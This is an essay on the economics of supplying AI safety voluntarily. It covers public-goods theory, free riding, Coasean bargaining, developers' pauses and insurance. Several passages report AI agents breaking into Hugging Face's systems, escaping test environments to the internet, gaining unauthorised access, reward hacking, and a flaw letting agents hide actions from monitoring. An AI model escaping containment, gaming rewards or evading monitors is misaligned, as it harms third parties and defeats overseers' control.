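# Supplying AI safety without state coercion: firms, donors, contracts, norms, standards and industry bodies

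## What kind of good AI safety is and why it is undersupplied

AI safety is the work of preventing accidents, misuse and other harm from artificial intelligence systems. It includes researching alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its developers and users intend), testing for dangerous abilities, protecting models against theft, and delaying or withholding products. Much of the work falls to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Universities, charities and government institutes also take part.

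Many of the people who benefit from AI safety work never pay for it. A developer that publishes a way to detect deception in a model gives the method to its competitors, and one that delays a dangerous release protects people who will never be its customers. Economists treat such benefits as public goods, and they usually predict that people acting separately will supply too little of them. The usual remedy is a tax or a legal requirement. Other remedies are voluntary. Firms may fund safety work out of self-interest, donors may give, and rivals may sign contracts or follow shared norms. Which of these can work depends on what kind of good a given piece of safety work is.

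### Public, club and common-pool goods

Economists sort goods by whether they are rivalrous, meaning one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable, meaning the provider can shut out people who do not pay. *Public Goods*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives national defence as the textbook public good because it is neither. Food and clothes are both, which makes them private goods. A club good is excludable but can serve many users at once. A common-pool resource, such as a fish stock, is rivalrous but hard to keep people from using.

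AI safety includes public goods, club goods, private goods and common-pool resources. A published alignment method is a public good, since any laboratory can apply it without leaving less of it for others. Incident reports that companies share inside an industry body are a club good, because additional readers do not use them up but the body can withhold them from outsiders. The time of people who can competently test a frontier model is scarce, and a week spent on one model cannot be spent on another. Their time is a private good when they charge for it. When anyone can use it without paying, as when volunteers maintain a free testing tool and answer everyone's requests, it is a common-pool resource that heavy users can exhaust.

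Few things fit the definition of a public good perfectly, and most real cases are public to a degree. In *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, the economist James Buchanan called the orthodox definition highly restrictive because it requires one unit of the good to be equally available to everybody in the community.

### How much of AI safety is public

Michael Wulfsohn's *Friendly AI as a global public good* (2016), published on the website of the research group AI Impacts, makes an early version of the argument. It treats safe superintelligence, deployed for the benefit of humanity, as a global public good with several components, each with its own obstacles. Wulfsohn had in mind a future in which governments build the systems, so his conclusions apply only partly to companies.

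The fullest treatment is *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), by sixteen researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and other institutions. They argue that markets may underprovide safety because a company bears the whole cost of a safety measure but captures only part of the benefit. Each company, research institute or country can then wait for others to act. They add that safety knowledge is hard to contain. Intellectual property can delay the spread of an advance in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), but researchers often post preprints and open-source code, and the knowledge eventually spreads.

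This argument is strongest for the outcome, a low chance of an AI catastrophe, which nobody can enjoy alone or withhold from others. It is weaker for the inputs needed to produce that outcome. Blomquist and colleagues themselves class computing power, research money and specialised staff as rivalrous and excludable, and they note that countries may keep safety tools private to preserve a technological lead. Much safety work is also part of the product. A bank that pays for a model that follows instructions and does not leak customer data receives a private good, and the developer receives the payment.

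Safety work also differs in how closely it is tied to capability, meaning what a system can do. According to Blomquist and colleagues, content monitoring, testing protocols, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms are fairly separable from capability. Alignment research and methods for supervising very capable systems often make the systems more useful as well. This overlap gives a company a commercial reason to do the work, which eases the undersupply, but also a reason to keep the results secret, which turns a potential public good back into a private one.

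Calling AI safety a public good has drawbacks. Blomquist and colleagues warn that companies may invest less in safety advances if everyone expects them to give those advances away. Describing safety as a shared global responsibility can also obscure the particular responsibility of the few developers and states that create most of the risk. The public-good analysis therefore applies best to safety work that a developer cannot charge for or use to improve its products.

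### Samuelson's condition and the free rider

In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson worked out how much of a public good a society should want. For a private good, each buyer compares the price with his or her own benefit. A public good serves everyone at once, so the benefits have to be added up. Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, states the resulting rule for the case in which taxes do not distort behaviour: supply is efficient only if the sum of what each person would give up for one more unit equals the cost of that unit. If *G* is the amount of the good, *b*ᵢ(*G*) its value to person *i* and *c*(*G*) its cost, then in terms of marginal values (the change that one more unit brings):

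*b*₁′(*G*) + *b*₂′(*G*) + … + *b*ₙ′(*G*) = *c*′(*G*)

Suppose that five developers can each spend money on safety research and share the results, and that every dollar spent returns 40 cents to each of the five. The group gains two dollars for each dollar spent, but the developer that spends it gets back only 40 cents and loses 60. If all five put in $1 million, each receives $2 million and ends up $1 million ahead. If one holds back while the other four pay, it ends up $1.6 million ahead, and the four that pay each end up only $600,000 ahead. Enjoying a good that others paid for without contributing to it is called free riding. Each developer does better by holding back whatever the others do, so five developers that consider only their own returns will fund nothing.

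In practice, each further dollar of research yields less than the one before. Under Samuelson's condition, the five developers should keep spending until the next dollar returns only 20 cents to each of them, because those five returns together just cover the dollar. Acting separately, none of them would spend even the first dollar, since it returns only 40 cents to the developer who spends it.

A developer that is charged in proportion to what it says the research is worth to it will understate that value. The blog post *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017) reproduces a passage in which Samuelson wrote that each person has a selfish interest in giving "false signals" and pretending to care less about the good than he really does. Any voluntary scheme has to deal with such understatement as well as with reluctance to pay.

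Group size also affects whether people can cooperate to supply a shared good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes David Hume's observation that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each knows what the other intends and that the project will fail without him, but that a thousand people cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the burden to the rest. Few companies develop frontier AI, while very many people benefit from its safety, so the two neighbours' situation is closer to that of the companies than to that of the public they put at risk.

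### When one developer gains enough to pay alone

The prediction of zero funding depends on every developer's return being below a dollar. Suppose one of the five instead gains $1.10 from each dollar of research, while the other four still gain 40 cents each. That developer makes ten cents on every dollar it spends, so it funds the research without anyone's help, and the five together gain $2.70 per dollar. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the political economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea to great powers, which might supply some AI safety for their own sake and benefit the rest of the world too, but caution that states acting alone can feed a race and so undo part of the gain.

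A privileged group still gets too little safety. The paying developer stops once its own return on the next dollar spent falls to one dollar. If all five developers' returns shrink in proportion, the group would do best if spending continued until the payer's return fell to about 41 cents, where the five returns add up to a dollar. The other four have no reason to fund that extra spending.

The economist Hal Varian reached a similar result for computer security. In the simplest model in his paper *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and everyone else free rides. That party may not be the one that can do the work most cheaply, so the work may cost more than it needs to. A party that can commit to doing nothing before the others choose may leave the work to them, and total reliability is then the same as or lower than if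 everyone had chosen at once. A large developer with the most to lose from an industry-wide accident may therefore end up paying for safety research, but it also has a motive to wait and see whether a rival will.

### Best-shot, summation and weakest-link goods

In these examples the level of safety depends on the sum of what everyone spends, which is called the summation rule. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways. Under the best-shot rule the community gets only the largest single contribution, and under the weakest-link rule only the smallest. Varian illustrates the three rules with the defence of a city, which may depend on one wall whose strength depends on all the builders' combined work, on the highest of several walls, or on a wall that is only as good as its lowest stretch.

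AI safety work falls into the same categories. Blomquist and colleagues classify breakthroughs in formal verification (mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified) as best-shot, because once someone makes the discovery others can use it. They classify the joint drafting of safety assessment standards as aggregate effort. Basic monitoring in every jurisdiction where AI is developed is their weakest-link case, for the same reason that disease surveillance has to cover every country. The table classifies other safety work in the same way.

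| Rule | What decides the level | Examples in AI safety | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-shot | The largest contribution | A new alignment method; a free testing tool | One willing payer |
| Summation | All contributions together | Hours of testing; pooled incident data; repeat studies | Many contributors, though no particular one |
| Weakest-link | The smallest contribution | Security of copied or shared models; restraint on dangerous releases; pacing (holding the growth of capability to a speed that safety work can match) | Nearly every frontier developer |

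Wulfsohn uses a finer scheme from the political economist Scott Barrett. Wulfsohn classes the technical problem of controlling a superintelligent system as a "single best effort" good, like defence against asteroids, and expects governments to make a substantial attempt to solve it if they are not racing one another. He puts refraining from a race, or from seizing the benefits for one country, in a separate category that Barrett calls mutual restraint, which also includes not using nuclear weapons. Another of Barrett's categories is coordination, where the parties need only do the same thing, such as use a common standard for measuring time. Such agreements are largely self-enforcing once enough parties have joined.

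Hirshleifer found that undersupply is milder than usual for weakest-link goods and worse than usual for best-shot goods, which seems at first to reverse the order of difficulty in the table. This is because a person who slacks on a weakest-link good lowers the level for himself too, and cannot rely on anyone else to make up the loss. With a best-shot good, one person's effort makes everyone else's unnecessary. Experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, agreed with the theory.

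The result depends on the parties being alike. Varian's formulas can be used to build a numerical example. Suppose the chance of avoiding an accident is 1 − *e*⁻ˣ, where *x* is the effort of the least careful of five developers. Each developer values avoiding the accident at 1 and pays 0.1 per unit of effort. Each will then match the others up to a 90% chance of safety, which is also the best level for the group. If one developer's cost rises to 0.5, it stops at the effort that gives a 50% chance, and the other four stop there too, since any further effort of theirs would be wasted. The best level for the group is now 82%. Varian concludes that where costs differ, weakest-link systems become less reliable as more parties join, because the outcome depends on the party whose effort costs the most.

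Even with identical developers, 90% is only the best of many possible outcomes. If each developer expects the others to do nothing, it makes sense to do nothing too, so each needs some assurance that the others will do their part. Restraint in AI is even harder than the model allows, because a developer that breaks a shared limit may take its rivals' customers, whereas a builder who neglects his stretch of the wall only saves himself labour. This incentive is central to formal models of AI races.

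How undersupplied a good is and how hard it is to organise are therefore separate questions. A best-shot good can exist even when it is badly underfunded, because one payer is enough to produce it, but a limit may protect nobody if one out of five developers ignores it.

### How much people give in the laboratory

The theory so far assumes that everyone is selfish. Since the 1970s researchers have tested that assumption by giving people real money and the chance to free ride. *Public Goods* (Ledyard 1993), a survey for the *Handbook of Experimental Economics*, describes a simple version. Four students receive $5 each and privately choose how much of it to put into an envelope. The experimenter doubles the total and divides it equally among the four, so each dollar given returns 50 cents to the giver. Selfish players would give nothing, but the group does best if everyone gives everything.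 Groups typically contribute between 40% and 60% of their money.

Giving usually falls with repetition. In a 1984 study that Ledyard singles out for its careful design, Mark Isaac, James Walker and Susan Thomas had groups of four or ten students at the University of Arizona play ten rounds through computer terminals. Across all treatments, students gave 51% of their tokens in the first round and 37% in the last. When each dollar given returned 30 cents to the giver, giving fell from 43% to 17%; at 75 cents it stayed near 60% throughout. The five developers in the earlier example get back 40 cents, which is closer to the lower return. Larger groups did not give less, and at the low return groups of ten gave 33% on average while groups of four gave 19%.

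The decline may be strategic, with players giving early to encourage others and stopping as the end approaches. James Andreoni tested this with groups of five and a return of 50 cents. Some players kept the same partners for ten rounds, while a computer reshuffled the others after each round so that they had no one to encourage. If strategy explained the early giving, players with fixed partners should have given more than the reshuffled players, but they gave less. Their giving fell from 24 of their 50 tokens to 6, while the reshuffled players' giving fell from 25 to 12. Ledyard treats this as evidence against the strategic explanation, though he adds that the reshuffled players may simply learn more slowly because their groups keep changing.

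Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, offer a better-supported explanation. They first measured how much each person wanted to give at every possible level of giving by others. The same people then played ten one-shot games and stated what they expected others to contribute. Many were conditional cooperators, who give more when they expect others to give more, but they preferred to give somewhat less than the others did. These small shortfalls compound, so giving can collapse even if nobody sets out to free ride. If everyone gives nine-tenths of what the group gave last time, a group that starts at 50% is down to 19% by the tenth round.

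How far this carries over to AI developers is uncertain. There are few frontier developers and they can talk to one another, which favours cooperation. In an early experiment by Robyn Dawes and colleagues, relevant discussion raised the share of cooperators from 31% to 71%. But developers gain unequally from safety, which works against cooperation. Palfrey and Prisbrey (1993), in *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments*, found much more free riding when they varied how much each player's private money was worth relative to the public good. They also found that contributions fell very little over repeated rounds, so the usual decline is not universal. Another difference is that a student in an experiment gives away a few dollars of pocket money, whereas a chief executive spends shareholders' funds and has to explain the expense. The experiments make some initial goodwill plausible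 but give little reason to expect it to last unaided. Chances to punish free riders or to earn a reputation can sustain it.

### What counts as non-coercive

An arrangement is non-coercive, as the term is used here, if it rests on consent and nobody faces a tax, mandate or legal penalty for declining to take part. Social disapproval, lost business and court enforcement of contracts do not make it coercive. For example, a developer that signs a contract to contribute to a joint research fund and then withholds the money may have to pay damages, but it was free not to sign.

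Tort law, under which courts make people pay for harm they have caused, is harder to classify. It is coercive, because a developer owes damages whether or not it agreed to the rules. Varian shows that, under the summation rule, it can produce the efficient level of care by making the party who could prevent a failure at the lowest cost pay for everyone's losses. Weakest-link goods need a negligence rule, which holds a party liable only if it fell short of a set standard of care. It is sensible to treat existing tort law as part of the setting in which companies choose. Their responses to it, such as buying insurance or seeking certification, then count as voluntary, while a new liability statute would be a mandate.

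Pledges brokered by a government are formally non-coercive, since a company can refuse without breaking the law. But its consent means less if officials have hinted that refusal will lead to regulation or the loss of public contracts, and an observer often cannot tell whether the company signed because it agreed with the pledge or because it feared the consequences of refusing. Funding can also be only partly voluntary. If a prize fund gets half its budget from donors and half from a government grant, the researchers enter freely and the donors choose to give, but taxpayers have no choice about funding the grant. Only the donors' half shows what voluntary funding can raise.

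## Safety that firms pay for out of self-interest

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the decision-maker. An arrangement internalises it by making the decision-maker bear the cost or receive the benefit. A developer that internalises most of the harm its models could do will pay for a good deal of safety even without a pledge, donor or new law. Customers, accidents, private bargains, mergers and company charters can all lead developers to internalise harm, but each depends on conditions that AI development only partly meets.

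### Customers and the firm's own losses

A company that lets an AI agent edit its software will pay more for one that does not delete files or leak passwords. The developer can then charge enough to recover the cost of making the agent reliable. This works when the buyer is the one who would suffer the harm and can judge the product before relying on it.

When someone misuses a model, the victim is often not the customer, so customers gain little from a model that refuses to help attack third parties. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards on Astra, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems. In tests that tried to trick the model into helping, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for the company's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warned that the extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate users,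 including people who defend computer systems. These customers give up some convenience to protect others, so the company cannot expect them to pay more for the checks.

Some customers want fewer limits. According to an account from Fudan University, the US Department of Defense asked Anthropic in early 2026 to remove restrictions on the use of its models from a contract up for renewal. Anthropic refused. On 27 February the president directed federal agencies to suspend their use of Anthropic's technology, and the company began legal proceedings. The account describes the restrictions as part of Anthropic's brand, so they may have attracted other customers, but Anthropic lost a large one by keeping them.

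An accident can also delay a developer's work and cost it money. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and announced new security protocols after the break-in. Victims may also claim compensation, but that prospect motivates a firm only if victims can trace the harm to the firm and it has the money to pay. Its managers must also expect to still be in their jobs when the firm has to pay, though an insurer can turn a distant loss into a present expense by charging a premium for the risk.

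### Bargaining between the affected parties

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase argued that the parties to an externality can sometimes settle it themselves. Suppose a developer's model does $100,000 of damage a year to one website operator, and a filter to prevent it would cost the developer $50,000. If the operator has a right to compensation, the developer will install the filter because it is cheaper than paying for the damage. If the operator has no such right, it can offer the developer $70,000 to install the filter, and both gain. The developer installs the filter in both cases, and the legal rule affects only who pays for it.

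The argument requires clear legal rights, few parties and cheap negotiation. Coase himself stressed that these conditions rarely hold, so it usually matters who has the right. Even a fairly small number of parties can fail to agree. When Danish waterworks tried to pay farmers to change how they cultivated their land, the farmers used their better knowledge of the costs to hold out for more than full compensation. This prolonged the talks and may have led the waterworks to end them.

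With billions of parties, negotiation costs more than any agreement could be worth. Suppose a safeguard costs $400 million and spares each of eight billion people an expected loss of ten cents, making it worth $800 million. The net gain is only five cents per person, so the deal is not worth making if finding each person, explaining the risk and collecting the money costs more than that. Each person would also do better to let the others pay.

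Giving the public the right to refuse does not help. The developer would then need eight billion permissions, and any one person could hold out for a large share of the gain. Some of those at risk are children or not yet born, so they could not give permission. Nobody knows the size of the risk with any confidence, and the developer usually knows more about it than the people it would bargain with. If the public instead paid the developer to hold back, the developer would have a reason to exaggerate what it would otherwise do.

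A handful of developers could negotiate with one another far more easily. But left to themselves, they would weigh only their own losses, not the public's.

### Beekeepers and lighthouses

In 1952 James Meade used orchards and bees as an example of benefits that private bargains supposedly could not supply. Bees pollinate the blossom and feed on it, and Meade assumed that neither the orchard owner nor the beekeeper could charge the other. Steven Cheung studied the orchards of Washington State and reported in *The Fable of the Bees* (1973) that the two sides had been making contracts for years. Apple growers, whose blossom yields little honey, paid beekeepers to bring hives. Where a crop yielded plenty of honey, the beekeepers paid the farmers. Because bees also stray into neighbouring orchards, growers customarily expected one another to hire about as many hives per acre as their neighbours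 did. Anyone could count the hives, and the neighbours met again every year. An AI developer is in a similar position with a large business customer, but not with the general public.

Coase found in *The Lighthouse in Economics* (1974) that private individuals had built and run lighthouses in England and Wales since the seventeenth century and lived off tolls that ships paid in port. In 1820 they still ran 22 of the 46 lights. Parliament later transferred the private lights to Trinity House, the chartered body that ran the rest. Coase used this history to challenge the view that only government could provide such a service. The lighthouse had been the standard example because a ship can use the light without paying.

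Later work by David Van Zandt, in *The Lessons of the Lighthouse* (1993), and Elodie Bertrand, in *The Coasean Analysis of Lighthouse Financing* (2006), corrected the story by pointing out how much the lighthouse owners depended on the state. The Crown granted the right to run a light, set the toll and obliged ships calling at the port to pay it. The builders were private, but the arrangement was not voluntary in the sense used here. It also depended on being able to collect the toll at the port. An AI developer can similarly charge customers for access to its model, but it has no such way to collect from others who might suffer from its accidents.

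### Mergers and founding documents

If two firms impose costs on each other, a merger makes one owner bear those costs. In the earlier example of five developers, each dollar of safety research returned 40 cents to each developer, so none would pay. If two merged, they would get back 80 cents per dollar and still fund nothing. If three merged, they would get back $1.20 and begin to pay, provided that the new company kept all the benefits its parts had enjoyed separately. But a merger on that scale would also give the company power to raise prices, so competition authorities might block it. Harm to everyone outside the merged firm would remain an externality.

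Common ownership has a similar but weaker effect. Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and would lose money on both if an accident at one drove customers away from the other. But an investor with a minority stake seldom decides how a laboratory tests its models.

Founding documents instead change the goals a firm is supposed to pursue. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, the company would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic are now public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake, and not the public, can sue to enforce that duty.

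A mission binds a firm only if someone inside it has the power and the will to enforce it. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within days. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him, but the company's value depended on staff who could leave. Firms can also rewrite safety policies that are not part of their charters, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped a pledge to pause.

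### One model provider and several competing firms

Most companies that use AI buy access to somebody else's model and build their own product on top. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) asks who pays for safety when one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelled bookings. If a chatbot does, its agency suffers the penalty or the damage to its reputation, and the provider suffers nothing directly.

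The game has four steps:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. It negotiates a fee with each firm separately.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add.
4. The firms compete for customers.

Both kinds of training consist mainly of collecting data on which to train the model. If *s* is the useful part of the provider's safety data and *k* is what a firm adds, the firm's cost per unit of output is:

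*c* = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *s*)ᵝ

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* sets the size of the added cost from imperfect training, and β measures how quickly more data reduces that added cost. The provider's data is less relevant to each firm's business than the firm's own, so *s* is smaller than *n*, the amount the provider collects. Tsoy sets *s* = *n*^ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1.

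Each firm wants a certain total level of safety and pays for whatever part the provider has not supplied. If the provider supplies slightly more, every firm supplies correspondingly less and the total does not change. The total rises only if the provider supplies more than the firms want, in which case they stop investing altogether. This can happen when there are many firms, because one round of training by the provider serves them all.

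Competition makes the firms invest more than would be best for the industry's profits. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take customers from its rivals. The agency counts the whole gain, although for the industry part of it is only a transfer from one firm to another. In Tsoy's formulas, a small cut in one firm's costs is worth more to that firm than to the industry by a factor of:

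(2 + γ(*m* − 2)) / (2 − γ)

Here *m* is the number of firms, and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With five firms and γ at 0.5, the factor is about 2.3. If β is 1, each firm aims for about 53% more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit, but about 3% less than would be best for the firms and their customers together. If the products are more alike, with γ at 0.8, each firm aims for about 9% more than that joint optimum. However, this measure of the joint benefit leaves out any harm to consumers from accidents that the firm does not bear through fines or lost sales. More competition also does not always mean more safety, because adding firms reduces each firm's profit and so the amount of safety it wants.

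The provider may invest too little. Its training helps every firm, but it earns only the share of the gain that it can win in fee negotiations, which take place after it has spent the money. A provider that charges by subscription and wins half the gain collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry, if ρ is 0.5 and the firms are still adding their own training. Total safety does not fall in this case, but five firms each pay to train away the same faults. If the provider does all the safety work, too small a share does lower total safety. With five firms and γ at 0.5, the provider falls short of the industry's best level whenever its share is below about 43%.

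The firms would be willing to pay the provider jointly for more safety, but each negotiates alone, so six parties with a common interest miss the kind of bargain Coase described. Tsoy also finds, consistent with Coase, that if the law moved part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider would raise its fees to match and investment would stay the same. A single owner who coordinated all the investment would end the duplication, but also the rivalry that drives the firms' extra spending.

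Tsoy does not test the model on data. The model covers everyday faults, such as toxic output and unqualified advice, but not catastrophic risk. Within those limits, it is a reasonable explanation of why businesses demand a well-behaved chatbot and why each may still leave too much of the work to the others.

### What developers give away

Developers also publish safety work that anyone can use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, which sets out how a company plans to manage the risks of more capable models. In October 2025 Anthropic published the code of Petri, a tool that uses AI agents to probe other models for bad behaviour, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a downloadable model that checks text against a safety policy.

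Firms also give away research papers and experimental results. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment on reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a high score without doing the task. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments (sets of practice tasks with automatic scoring) that allowed reward hacking. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems to get a better score. None of the company's public models behaved as badly in the same simulations. Any developer that trains models on automatically scored tasks can learn from the result without repeating the experiment.

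Disclosing an accident can have the same value. When OpenAI reported that its models had escaped from a test environment, Anthropic checked its own records and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. OpenAI's later security work also helped people outside AI. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, while testing its own defences. The Brotli project issued corrected versions after OpenAI disclosed the flaw.

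In each of these cases the developer had its own reasons to do the work, and sharing it afterwards cost little, so they are weaker evidence on whether a company would fund research that mainly helps others. There are also few figures on spending. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the activity being monitored. Anthropic reported that it had temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Neither company stated what share of its research or budget goes to safety, so these figures don't show whether safety work is keeping up with capability work.

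### The pauses of 2026

Stopping work costs a firm more than publishing it, but OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped work several times in 2026 without an agreement that their rivals would stop too.

| Firm and date | What it stopped | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Training of Mythos Preview, which it took back to an earlier version | Signs of reward hacking | Three days of training lost |
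| Anthropic, April | All changes to its main training environments | Faults appearing faster than staff could review them | About a month |
| OpenAI, July and August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic, July and August | Outside cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Unauthorised access to real systems by Claude models | Several weeks for the training environments, some of them longer |
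| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | A research model's access to the internet | 11 days |

Reinforcement learning, the kind of training that OpenAI stopped, rewards a model for completing tasks. The July break-in happened when agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face instead of solving the problems set for them. OpenAI at first stopped all work in which its frontier models could run code or use tools that reached the internet from its research computers. It then said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety policy. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI had committed to safeguards for such a model during development as well as at release. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of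 Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), that policy required the slowdown. However, OpenAI wrote the policy and can amend it.

In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training again and set teams of agents to attack its defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that some agents escaped their test environments and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked.

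Anthropic's summer incidents happened because an outside tester's environment was connected to the internet by mistake, although the models had been told it was not. Anthropic paused the tests while it added a monitor that blocks escape attempts as they happen. The April freeze happened because the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use as faulty and reinstated them only once they were fixed.

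The companies did not publish the calculations behind these decisions, so their motives must partly be inferred. The pauses were costly, and OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". But carrying on could have led to another break-in, with more claims for compensation and more customers lost. OpenAI has had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The developers' own systems were also at risk, and Anthropic lists its models hacking out of its systems among the dangers it must now guard against. A model trained to cheat is also a worse product, and discarding three days of training costs less than finding the fault after release. Fear of regulation and sincere concern for the public may also have played a part.

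Most of the stoppages lasted only as long as the repairs, which suggests that the firms were fixing specific faults rather than holding capability back until safety research caught up. The firms still missed some faults. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

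### Harms that stay off the firm's accounts

Hugging Face could see that someone had broken into its systems, and OpenAI could trace the attack to its own agents. Many harms can't be traced this way. If machine-written text makes online reviews a little less trustworthy, millions of people each lose a little, and nobody can show which developer was responsible. Customers don't cancel contracts because of this harm, so developers lose no revenue from it.

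A catastrophe would be easy to notice but too large for any company to pay for. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion runs a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion. Its shareholders can lose at most the $1 trillion the company is worth, so their expected loss is $1 billion. On financial grounds, they would pay no more than that to remove the risk, which is 1% of the expected harm. Executives who fear for their own lives have another reason to be careful, but they may believe a rival would take the same risk if they stopped.

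A developer also has to know about a risk before it can weigh it. In its assessment of the summer's incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release had not warned it of misbehaviour this severe, so it found out from the incidents themselves. Learning about a risk this way is tolerable when the result is a break-in, but not when it is a catastrophe.

Anthropic similarly argues that a company can put safety ahead of speed in its own decisions, but that preventing a race across the whole field requires verifiable coordination between government and industry.

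## Insurance and opt-in certification

A liability insurer collects a yearly premium from a company and pays the claims if the company harms someone, so it has a reason to make the company safer. Certification gives a developer a different reason to be careful. An outside body checks the developer against a published standard, and passing may help the developer win customers, buy insurance or defend itself in court.

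### How an insurer pays for safety

Suppose a company runs an AI agent that makes payments for its customers. An insurer estimates the chance of a $50 million loss at 2% a year, so expected claims are $1 million a year. It charges $1.3 million to cover its costs and profit. The insurer then inspects the company and finds that nothing checks the agent's payments before they go out. A monitoring system costing $300,000 a year would halve the chance of a loss, cutting expected claims by $500,000. The insurer offers to take $400,000 off the premium if the company installs the system. The company would save $100,000 a year after paying for the system, and the insurer would expect to gain the same amount because expected claims would fall by more than the premium.

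The insurer can make the monitoring system a condition of the policy and refuse to pay if the company switches it off. It may also fund research into better monitoring, because any fall in claims before the next renewal adds to its profit.

Insurance can also make a company less careful, which economists call moral hazard. If the premium stays the same whatever the company does, the company has no financial reason to spend $300,000 preventing a loss that someone else will pay for. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, though the company did not fund the research.

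Insurers' record of reducing harm in other fields is mixed. American drivers who let their insurer monitor them were safer than average to begin with and became 30% safer. Car insurers ran crash tests long before the federal safety agency did. Pollution insurance appears to reduce catastrophic accidents, such as leaks from waste storage tanks, but in some studies it is associated with more small, frequent ones. Insurers can also reduce claims without reducing harm. For example, some cyber insurers have provided lawyers who help clients hide damaging information after a breach.

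### Underwriters Laboratories and the nuclear insurers

When electric lighting spread in the 1890s, fire insurers needed to know which wires and lamps were safe. If one insurer had paid to find out, its competitors would have benefited too, so insurers in Chicago jointly backed a laboratory that the engineer William Henry Merrill opened in 1894. It became Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products against published safety standards and lets manufacturers that pass use its mark. Manufacturers paid for the tests because insurers and building inspectors preferred marked goods. The laboratory began without a legal mandate, but many American localities later wrote such testing into their electrical codes, so part of its influence now rests on law.

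The state was involved in nuclear insurance from the start. Utilities would not build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, and insurers would not offer it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy insurance, clarified who was liable and promised government money for losses above the insured amount. Insurers then pooled their funds in what is now American Nuclear Insurers. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds a surcharge to the premium based on what it finds.

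According to Trout, a 1981 study inferred from insurers' premiums that they put the chance of serious damage to a reactor core at about 1 in 400 per year of operation. A government-commissioned report had put it at 1 in 20,000. Accident records later showed that the insurers' estimate was closer.

From 1975, the law required all nuclear plant operators to help pay for the damage after a major accident at any plant, but this did not lead them to police one another. Insurance from American Nuclear Insurers did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. After the accident, the operators set up Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. To get its cover, a plant owner must belong to the industry's peer-review institute, whose inspections affect the premium.

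Trout thinks mutuals prevent losses better than investor-owned insurers do. Their members keep the savings from lower claims, know the business and can put pressure on careless colleagues. But we cannot tell from the nuclear case how much the mutual contributed to the later improvement, because the accident had frightened every operator and the federal regulator could revoke a plant's licence.

### Which AI risks insurers can cover

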